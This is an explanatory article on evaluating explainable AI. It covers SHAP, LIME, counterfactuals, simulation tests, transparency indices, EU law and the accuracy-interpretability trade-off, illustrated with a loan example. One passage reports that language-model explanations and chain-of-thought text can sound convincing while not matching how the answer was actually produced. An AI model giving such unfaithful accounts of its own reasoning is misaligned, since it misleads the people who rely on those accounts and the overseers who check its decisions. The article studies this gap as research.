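# How Explainable AI Is Evaluated: Measures of Accuracy, Transparency, Fairness and Trust

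## What is an explanation of an AI decision, and what about it can be measured?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output, or how the system behaves in general. Any information given to a person about either counts as an explanation in this field. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could already list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Newer systems mostly learn from data instead. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, can contain millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read those numbers as rules. Researchers therefore developed methods that generate explanations for such models, and later methods that score those explanations.

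### One refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a bank's software refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and owes £12,000. What the applicant can learn about the refusal depends on the model and on the kind of explanation the bank gives.

Some models need no extra method to explain their decisions because the model itself is the explanation. Suppose the bank uses a scorecard that adds a point for every £1,000 of income, subtracts a point for every £1,000 of debt and approves at 33 points. The applicant, with £30,000 of income and £12,000 of debt, can work out that they scored 18 points and fell 15 short.

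Now suppose the bank uses a neural network that estimates the chance of repayment. The estimate for this applicant is 55%, and the bank requires 70%. A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The applicant might receive a short list showing that income lowered the estimate by 8 percentage points and debt lowered it by 12.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is a widely used way to get such numbers. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the network's average estimate over all applicants, say 75%, and adds the facts about this applicant one at a time. If income comes first, the estimate drops from 75 to 69, and adding the debt takes it down to 55. If debt comes first, the estimate drops from 75 to 65, and income accounts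 for the remaining 10 points. The order matters because this network penalises debt more heavily when income is low. SHAP averages over all orders, which gives income 8 points and debt 12, adding up to the full fall from 75 to 55. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit both adds up like this and meets two other reasonable conditions. The software has to approximate, since even ten features allow 3,628,800 orders. A common shortcut treats the features as unrelated, so the network may have to score combinations of income and debt that hardly any real applicant has.

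A *surrogate model* is a simple model that imitates a complex one. The bank could fit a two-question decision tree (income under £40,000? debt over £10,000?) to the network's past decisions and show the applicant the tree. If the tree and the network give the same decision on 92 of 100 applications, the tree has a fidelity of 92%. Fidelity compares only outputs, so the tree may reach the same refusal in a different way.

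LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), builds a surrogate for a single decision. It generates many random variants of the application, slightly changing details such as income and debt, and records the network's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, counting close variants more than distant ones and keeping only a handful of features. The weights in that sum are the explanation, so LIME is both a surrogate and a feature attribution. It describes the network only near this applicant. A feature that matters at £30,000 may be irrelevant at £90,000. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that counting close variants more made the method fairly robust to noise from the random sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrated sources of uncertainty in the fitting that users should not overlook.

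A *counterfactual* explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision. The standard example is a loan decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) describe an applicant who was refused on an income of £30,000 but would have got the loan on £45,000. A counterfactual can be found without looking inside the model, which also protects the bank's trade secrets. But a decision usually has several counterfactuals. On the scorecard above, an income of £45,000 with the same debt would reach 33 points, and so would £40,000 with the debt cut to £7,000. Wachter and colleagues note that the smallest change is not always the most useful to report, because some facts about a person are much harder to change than others.

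Finally, the bank could have a language model write the applicant a letter saying, for example, that their income is modest relative to their existing debt. The letter would probably read better than any of the explanations above, but it might not reflect how the network made its decision. According to Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce convincing text, with no guarantee that it describes the model accurately. The same problem arises when a language model makes the decision itself and writes out its reasoning first (a *chain of thought*). *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such text is often highly plausible but does not necessarily match the process that produced the answer.

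At a 2025 research seminar summarised in *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined an explanation as a well-founded argument for why a conclusion is valid, whatever the model did to reach it. That definition seems fine for checking an answer to a science question, but it fits the refused applicant less well. Someone who suspects discrimination wants to know what drove the decision, and a good argument for refusal could exist even if discrimination drove it.

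### Model, explanation, person

The question of how good the bank's system is can refer to three different things. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) reviews fifteen earlier surveys and sorts their criteria by which of the three they evaluate.

- **The model.** Researchers measure its accuracy, and its group fairness, meaning equality of some statistic such as the approval rate across groups.
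- **The explanation.** Here the usual measures are faithfulness (how accurately it represents what the model does), stability (how little it changes when the input changes slightly) and size.
- **The person.** Studies test whether people understand the system, whether they trust it, and whether they rely on it, that is, actually follow its advice.

A good score on one of these guarantees nothing about the others. Suppose the network predicts repayment correctly for 95 of 100 borrowers, and suppose it also has the applicant's postcode. The letter about income and debt could still be fiction, because the postcode did most of the work. (Even the 95 is less solid than it looks. As Stumpf and colleagues observe, nobody ever finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the figure covers only people who got loans.)

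A bad model can still have a faithful explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on posts held back for testing. LIME then showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation correctly revealed a classifier that would fail on text from other sources.

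It is easy to make an explanation short and stable. If the bank sends every refused applicant the words "insufficient financial standing", the explanation is short and never changes, but it is worthless. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns about methods that return the same concept for every input.

The gap between explanation and person is perhaps the least intuitive. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a model that highlights random content words in the input when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. A loan officer who saw highlighted commas would grow suspicious, overrule the model in those cases and make better decisions than before. The officer's reliance on the model would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how it reached its output. Conversely, a faithful list of 300 feature contributions would not help most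 officers understand the decision.

### Words that change meaning between papers

The field has never agreed on its vocabulary, which makes much of this harder to see. Timo Speith, another speaker at the seminar, counted nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI in 160 publications, many of them synonyms or near-synonyms. The terminology is most confusing for faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues call it fidelity, as do Stumpf and colleagues, who dislike the overtones of belief and trust in "faithfulness". Jacovi and Goldberg use fidelity more narrowly, for how often a surrogate agrees with its model. That usage is worth keeping because a surrogate can often agree with its model without explaining it faithfully. In research on hallucination (fabricated content in language models' answers), faithfulness instead means how well the answer sticks to what the user supplied.

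"Stability" is used almost as inconsistently. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) it means consistency across repeated runs of one method on one input, while Stumpf and colleagues use it to mean consistency across similar inputs. The table gives one consistent set of meanings and lists the alternative terms a reader is likely to meet.

| Term | Meaning | Rival terms |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How accurately an explanation represents what the model does | Fidelity, correctness, descriptive accuracy |
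| Fidelity | How often a surrogate's predictions agree with the model's | Often a synonym for faithfulness |
| Plausibility | How convincing an explanation seems to people, faithful or not | Persuasiveness |
| Stability | How little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly | Robustness, continuity |
| Transparency | How far a model's workings, or the facts about a system's making and use, are open to inspection | Interpretability, explainability |

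"Interpretability" has no single agreed definition. Löfström and colleagues use it for a property of the model and "explainability" for what an added method does, while Jacovi and Goldberg use the two words interchangeably. The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility has been more stable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still takes it from Jacovi and Goldberg, along with their view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

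### Three levels of evaluation

Tests also differ in who, if anyone, takes part. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed the usual classification in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, with three levels ordered from most to least expensive.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real task. Loan officers would decide actual applications with and without the explanation, and the researcher would check whether it helps them catch more errors or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by another person help with the same task. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence available, but it takes experts' time and careful experimental design, and in lending the outcome may not be known for years.

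*Human-grounded* evaluation gives lay people a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or work out what would have to change to reverse the output. Lay people cost less than loan officers and are easier to recruit in large numbers. However, the task is further from the real setting, so a student's success in predicting the output for a simplified loan application doesn't show that a loan officer with forty files to review could do the same.

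*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no human participants and needs no ethics approval. A program computes a formal proxy, such as the number of features in the explanation. This approach assumes that earlier studies with people have shown that the proxy tracks what it stands for.

Few papers on explainable AI report testing it with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people. That percentage is probably too low, since the search would miss any paper that tested people without using one of those terms in its title or abstract. An earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences,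 which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five had evaluated with users. It may be more telling that 109 of the 237 relevant papers that did use such terms had no human evaluation. Some of the studies with people asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, yes or no.

### Does the measure capture the concept?

Using a proxy raises the question of *construct validity*, social scientists' term for whether a measure captures the concept it is named after. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example from American healthcare. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for extra care, but they used software that predicted future costs, because costs are on record and need is not. A patient who has trouble getting treatment costs less than an equally sick patient who gets it easily. Black and white patients with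 comparable needs had very different past costs, and in one such system only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black. Even if the software had predicted costs perfectly, it could still have missed the patients with the greatest need.

Jacobs and Wallach separate validity from *reliability*, which is whether a measure gives the same result when repeated. A measure can have one without the other, as *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) found with a questionnaire about explanations for a detector of fake reviews. The questionnaire covered six qualities of an explanation, including cognitive load, and 166 participants supplied 996 ratings of each. Answers to questions about the same quality agreed well with one another, but the six qualities correlated so strongly that they failed the statistical check for whether they were distinct. Participants may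 have been reporting something closer to one general impression than six separate judgments. The study kept the six scores separate because earlier research treats them as different concepts, but called differences between them provisional.

### A census of the metrics

In January 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues published the most complete count of functionally-grounded metrics. They reviewed 1,459 articles, kept the 362 that proposed a new metric or a variant of one, and merged these metrics into 41 groups. They matched each group to one or more of seven desired properties. An explanation should be concise (parsimony), fit human expectations (plausibility), exist for every case (coverage), reflect the model's true reasoning (which they call fidelity), stay similar for similar cases (continuity), come out the same when repeated (consistency), and be quick and widely applicable (efficiency).

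The 41 groups are spread very unevenly across the seven properties. Eighteen address faithfulness directly and three more do so in part. Plausibility has 12, coverage and consistency have two each, and efficiency has one. Dembinsky and colleagues regard faithfulness as the foundation, since an explanation that need not be true of the model could be anything, so the concentration on it makes some sense. They also take the variety of ways to measure faithfulness as a sign that none is generally accepted.

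The most popular group of measures, with 119 papers, compares explanations with a known right answer. This raises a problem of construct validity when the right answer is a set of features that human annotators marked as important. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that the score then tends to reflect plausibility. A model may have used quite different features from the ones a person would choose, in which case a truthful explanation scores badly.

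Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score. Löfström and colleagues had found none in their fifteen surveys four years earlier. If the bank's explanations score 0.62 on a faithfulness metric, the bank can check whether another method scores better on the same metric, but not whether 0.62 is good enough to show the explanations to an applicant. Dembinsky and colleagues advise comparing the score with that of random or naive explanations, which at least gives a minimum to beat.

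The census deliberately excludes methods that rely on human participants, so it covers only the cheapest of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels. Its literature search ended in January 2025. Only two of its 41 groups have a documented use on explanations written as text, the kind in the bank's letter, while 25 apply to feature attributions.

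## How is transparency measured?

A bank that calls its loan software transparent could mean that people can read the model and follow it to a decision, that they can predict its decisions whether or not they can read it, or that the bank has published facts about it, such as where its training data came from. Researchers measure readability mostly by counting the model's parts, predictability by testing whether people can predict its decisions, and disclosure by scoring organisations against a checklist. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

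### Models people can read

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) described separately what it takes to understand a model as a whole, its parts and its training.

A person understands the whole model if they can use the input and the model's numbers to work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton called this *simulatability*. The loan applicant did this with the scorecard to work out their 18 points. In later experiments, the word has a broader meaning: how well a person can predict a model's output by any means.

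*Decomposability* requires each input, weight and calculation in a model to have a plain meaning, so that a person can understand each part. A scorecard with 300 lines would be too long to work through in one's head, but an applicant could still see that £1,000 of debt lowers the score by one point.

Lipton used *algorithmic transparency* to mean understanding the training procedure that produced the model. For a simple weighted sum, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on data that nobody has collected yet. Modern neural networks have no such guarantee. This probably matters more to a bank that retrains its model every month than to any applicant. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) later use the term to mean being able to follow the route from input to output. A program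 that finds the most similar past applicant and copies that decision is transparent in this newer sense, even though it needs almost no training.

Human loan officers fail on all three counts, as Lipton pointed out.

### Counting the parts

Researchers usually measure transparency by the number of features or rules a model uses, the depth of a decision tree (the most tests it can apply to one case), or the number of nonzero weights in a weighted sum. A model with lower numbers ought to be easier to follow.

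They can also measure the strength of interactions, or how much the effect of one feature depends on another. In the neural network from the loan example, income alone lowered the estimate by 6 percentage points and debt alone by 10, but the two together lowered it by 20. The interaction accounts for the remaining 4 points. To measure interactions across the whole model, they repeat this over many inputs and calculate the share of the variation in the output that no sum of separate feature effects can reproduce. If that share is near zero, a reader can consider one feature at a time.

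To see how the counts work, suppose the bank is choosing between two models. One is a list of three rules:

1. If debt is over £10,000 and income is under £35,000, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant missed two or more payments last year, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

The other is a decision tree that uses 20 features and applies ten yes-or-no tests to each applicant, with each result determining the next test.

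| Count | Rule list | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Features used | 3 | 20 |
| Most checks for one applicant | 3 | 10 |
| Checks in the whole model | 3 | 1,023 |
| Rules, counting each route through the tree as one | 3 | 1,024 |

For a single applicant, the tree takes only about three times as much work as the list. The difference is much larger for questions about the whole model, such as whether the bank could ever refuse someone who earns £60,000 and has never missed a payment. With the list, the answer is no, because neither refusal rule can apply to this person. With the tree, finding the answer might mean inspecting hundreds of routes. One more level of depth would add one question per applicant but double the number of routes. For this reason, Lipton suggested that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for one prediction.

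Nobody has established how small a model must be for a person to follow it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tries to ensure simulatability in decision trees by capping their depth, which makes it more likely that a person could follow them but does not test whether anyone can. Lipton argued that no type of model is inherently readable, and that a long rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* similarly warns that if a model had a very large number of simple rules, nobody could work out its decision by thought alone.

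One way to tie the counts to human understanding is to quiz people. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability as the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. For decomposability, the questions covered how the formula behaves when one variable changes within a given range. The paper also noted that no standard protocol existed for measuring either property.

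### How a small model can mislead

A model can be small because one of its features is itself complex. "Refuse anyone whose credit bureau score is below 580" is one rule with one feature, but the complex reasoning is in how the bureau calculates the score. A count of rules doesn't include this complexity, whereas Lipton's decomposability rules out such models because it requires the inputs themselves to be understandable.

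Weights can mislead too, because they depend on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example of a model that predicts flu risk, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

A person can understand a model correctly and still make a bad decision with it. Lipton describes a model, from work by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A doctor who understood the model perfectly and used it to decide who needed urgent care would have put asthma patients in danger. It is also unclear whether seeing a small model in full helps people notice its mistakes, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested in an experiment on reliance.

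### Can people predict what the model will do?

In a *forward simulation* test, people predict a model's output for a given input. In a *counterfactual simulation* test, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for a changed version of that input. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran the first such tests designed to isolate the effect of explanations.

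In several earlier experiments, people saw an explanation and then predicted the model's output for the same input. This can be trivial, since a LIME explanation includes an estimate of the output. Participants could also do well by guessing the right answer instead of the model's answer. One of Hase and Bansal's models was correct on 83% of cases, so a person who knew the right answers would have matched it 83% of the time without understanding it. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test cases on which the model was wrong as often as it was right.

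The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive or negative. The other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
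2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the output for the same new cases again.

Hase and Bansal measure how much the explanations helped by the change in accuracy between the second and fourth steps. They attribute any gain to the explanations alone, though participants also saw the examples a second time.

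In the counterfactual test, participants saw each input with its correct answer, the model's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. In half of the cases, the alteration changed the model's output.

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation: LIME; Anchor, which gives a rule that makes the output very likely; a prototype method, which shows the most similar known case; a decision boundary method, which edits the input step by step until the output flips; and a combination of all four. Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted the film review model's output about 63% of the time and the income model's about 71% of the time. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, first by data type and then, for the same responses,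 by test type.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even these are weak evidence, because one of the twenty comparisons would be expected to reach significance by chance if no explanation had any effect. The study could also easily have missed a real benefit, because the margins of error run from about 8 to 13 points either way. Some participants said they found it hard to remember what they had learned by the time they had to predict, so the forward test may partly measure memory.

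One failure shows that the explanations lacked information about what was necessary for the model's output. The model had judged a review positive that called a film "bittersweet", and Anchor gave that single word as a sufficient condition for the output. The altered review said "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and could not help participants predict that the output had changed to negative. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 answers on this item were correct after participants had seen explanations.

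Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings did not noticeably predict how well participants did on the test. For the income records, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. This is a good reason not to replace the test with asking people whether they like the explanation, though it does not prove that ratings are useless.

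Testing people is slow, so *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained an algorithm to do the participants' task and compared its forward simulation scores with those of Hase and Bansal's students. It reports that the algorithm did better with explanations that people could use than with those they could not. Such an algorithm seems useful for discarding bad explanations before recruiting anyone. A high score is less informative, since an algorithm may pick up patterns that no human reader would notice. Researchers have since applied simulation tests to language models. For example, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the counterfactual version on explanations that these models write.

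A person can score perfectly on a simulation test and still misunderstand the model. If people with low incomes tend to live in certain postcodes, an officer who believes that the software uses postcodes could correctly predict most of its refusals even though it uses income instead.

### What organisations disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which covers 13 companies. Each company can earn one point on each of 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and energy; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested for them; and 36 concern its use and effects after release.

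Seven companies reported on their own practices. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers then independently scored every indicator, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could respond before the scores became final, and scores rose by an average of almost 10 points at this stage.

The average final score was about 41. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies were least open about resources, where they averaged 9 points out of 34.

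The average had been 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. The comparison is less reliable than it looks because they changed the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 are new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, but it no longer does.

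A disclosure score measures what a company reports, not how well it behaves. A developer that pays its data workers badly and says so can earn the same point as one that pays them well. A developer can also earn a point without disclosing the fact in question. Under the 2025 rules, one that does not know how much energy its training run used can earn the point by admitting this and naming the supplier that does know. The score also depends on effort, since companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher.

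Disclosure is also different from having a readable model. Stanford CRFM's project website for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists scores of 32 for DeepSeek and 26 for Alibaba, even though anyone can download their models. IBM scored 95, but that does not mean a person could read its model like a scorecard or predict its answers. None of the 100 indicators covers whether someone denied a loan by a product built on the model can find out why.

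IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5, separately for different audiences, including users, the public and accident investigators. For users, level 1 requires basic information about how the system works, and level 2 adds interactive training material. At level 3 the user can ask why the system just did something, and at level 4 the user can ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 requires continuous explanations adapted to the user. The levels specify what a system must offer, so a system could reach level 4 with answers that few users understand.

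### What European law demands

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people who are subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what that means in practice in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, by automated means, as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

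An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the agency should hand over the customer's data, the formula, the value it assigned her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check the result, the agency would also have to list scores that the same formula produced in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice ruled that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the customer can tell which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, and a company must still explain its system even if the system is complex. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company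 that claims a trade secret must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep its general rule denying access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk uses of AI, which include credit scoring. Article 13 mainly protects the organisation that uses a system, such as a bank. The supplier must design the system so that the bank can interpret its output, and must provide instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) explains that Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output, such as a loan applicant, the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the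 GDPR right, it can therefore apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk rules for some uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among those uses. Article 13 was postponed too, and many published guides give the wrong date for these duties. The date for Article 86 is less clear. The amended timetable in *Article 113* postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could therefore argue that it owes nobody an Article 86 explanation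 until December 2027. The GDPR right already applies.

Counting the model's rules would not be enough to show that the bank complies, because the Court judges the explanation rather than the size of the model. A bank can comply while using a huge neural network if it explains the network well, but it can fail with a short formula if all it does is send the applicant the formula. A score on the transparency index would be almost irrelevant, since it describes what a developer publishes and the right belongs to an individual applicant.

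A counterfactual simulation test comes closest. If ordinary applicants could read the bank's explanations and then say which changes in their data would reverse a refusal, that would be decent evidence that the explanations are intelligible. But neither the judgment nor the two articles sets a pass mark, and an average across test participants cannot show that a particular applicant understood their own letter.

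The test would also have missed the problem in the Vienna case, because it measures only how well people understand an explanation. "Equal weighting" is short and easy to understand, and most people could probably have used it to predict a score. The court was concerned that the assessment behind the refusal had produced a different result from the one this explanation suggested.

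## Is a transparent model less accurate?

Whether a transparent model is less accurate depends on the data, which models count as simple and how researchers measure accuracy. Many researchers expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. For example, they would expect a bank's predictions to get worse if it replaced its neural network with a scorecard that applicants can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that this trade-off always exists.

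### What counts as accurate

The most obvious measure is the share of predictions that are correct, but a useless model can score well on it when the outcome is rare. Suppose 2 of 20 borrowers will default. Model A gives every borrower a 10% risk of default. Model B gives five borrowers, including both future defaulters, a risk of 60% and the other fifteen a risk of 20%. If the bank treats any risk above 50% as a prediction of default, A is right about 18 of the 20 borrowers, or 90%. B scores only 85% because it wrongly flags three good borrowers, even though it identifies both future defaulters and A identifies neither.

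The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) reflects this advantage. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repays, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Model A gets 0.5 because it gives everyone the same risk. Model B ranks each defaulter above 15 of the 18 borrowers who repay and ties them with the other three, so its AUC is 16.5/18, or 0.92.

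A model is well *calibrated* if its stated risks match how often the outcome happens. A is perfectly calibrated here, since it predicts a 10% risk and 10% of borrowers default. B overstates the risk in both of its groups. Only two of the five borrowers it rates at 60% default, and none of the fifteen it rates at 20% do. A bank that used B to set interest rates would charge too much.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

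To measure the trade-off, researchers fit models of increasing complexity to the same data and plot each model's accuracy on cases left out of training against a measure of its complexity. The *frontier* consists of the models that are more accurate than every simpler model. Suppose a list of three rules classifies 84% of loans correctly, a tree with 10 rules 86%, a tree with 40 rules 85% and a neural network 87%. The larger tree is not on the frontier, because the smaller one is more accurate. Choosing the three rules over the network lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points.

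*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and decision trees, then moving to more complex models through *generalised additive models* (GAMs). A GAM gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. The bank's scorecard is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line. In a more flexible GAM, the risk of default could fall steeply as income rises to £25,000 and then level off. A plain GAM still could not reproduce the extra 4 points the bank's network deducts when low income and high debt occur together.

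GAMs also show how the choice of complexity measure can create or hide a trade-off. A GAM with 46 curves is as complex as a neural network that uses the same 46 features if complexity is measured by the number of features. It is as simple as a model can be if complexity is measured by the strength of interactions between features, because it has none. If the GAM is accurate, the first measure classes it as a complex model and makes complexity look necessary for accuracy, while the second classes it as a simple one, so the trade-off shrinks or disappears.

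Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, thinks this is why the statistician Leo Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy in 2001. Breiman seems to have counted only linear models and trees from CART, a 1984 algorithm, as simple. CART chooses its tests by rules of thumb, whereas newer software can search for the best tree overall in seconds or minutes. Rudin counts any model that fits on a sheet of paper as simple, including GAMs. Rudin also points out that the US defence research agency DARPA illustrated the trade-off with a chart that had no data behind it and no units on either axis.

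### Why a simple model might be good enough

Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of incomes, debts and missed payments. Rudin argues that neural networks and other complex classifiers often do no better than much simpler ones on such data. One example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one.

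Readability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the results, finding problems in the data and correcting them. A benchmark with a fixed dataset would not measure this benefit.

The theoretical support for Rudin's view comes from the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model of a given type that is nearly as good as the best one. Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the set as all models *f* for which L(*f*) ≤ L(*f*\*) + ε, where L is the error, *f*\* is the best model and ε is a small margin. If the bank's best model misclassifies 13% of loans and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model of that type with an error of up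 to 14%.

Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model:

1. Many outcomes are noisy. Two borrowers with identical records can fare differently because one of them falls ill.
2. Complex models tend to fit the accidents in noisy training data and then do badly on new cases, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler types of model.
3. Within such a type, a larger share of the models are about equally good. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, showed that noisier datasets lead to larger shares, and report that the shares are often large in lending, healthcare and criminal justice.
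4. Simple functions can often approximate complex ones closely. The more room there is among the good models, the likelier it is that one of them is simple.

This explains why simple models often do well, but it doesn't guarantee that a bank can get a readable one. In the mathematics, a "simple" model is one from a smaller class of functions, such as polynomials of a lower degree, and a loan officer may not be able to read those. Finding the simple model can also take a lot of computation. How close a model must be to count as "nearly as good" depends on the choice of ε. Over 100,000 loans, a margin of one percentage point allows up to 1,000 extra mistakes.

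### What a readable model revealed about pneumonia

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount the history behind the pneumonia model that appeared to show asthma lowering the risk of death. In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. But a less accurate system based on readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk, and the researchers assumed that the networks had learned it too. They could have fixed that error, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what other errors of this kind the networks contained.

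Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a GAM with ten added terms for pairs of features. Of these patients, 10.86% died, so a program that predicted survival for everyone would be right 89% of the time. They tested the GAM on 4,352 patients held out from training. It had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Boosted trees and random forests both combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The comparison did not include a new neural network. The project's earlier network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so it was probably level with the GAM or slightly ahead.

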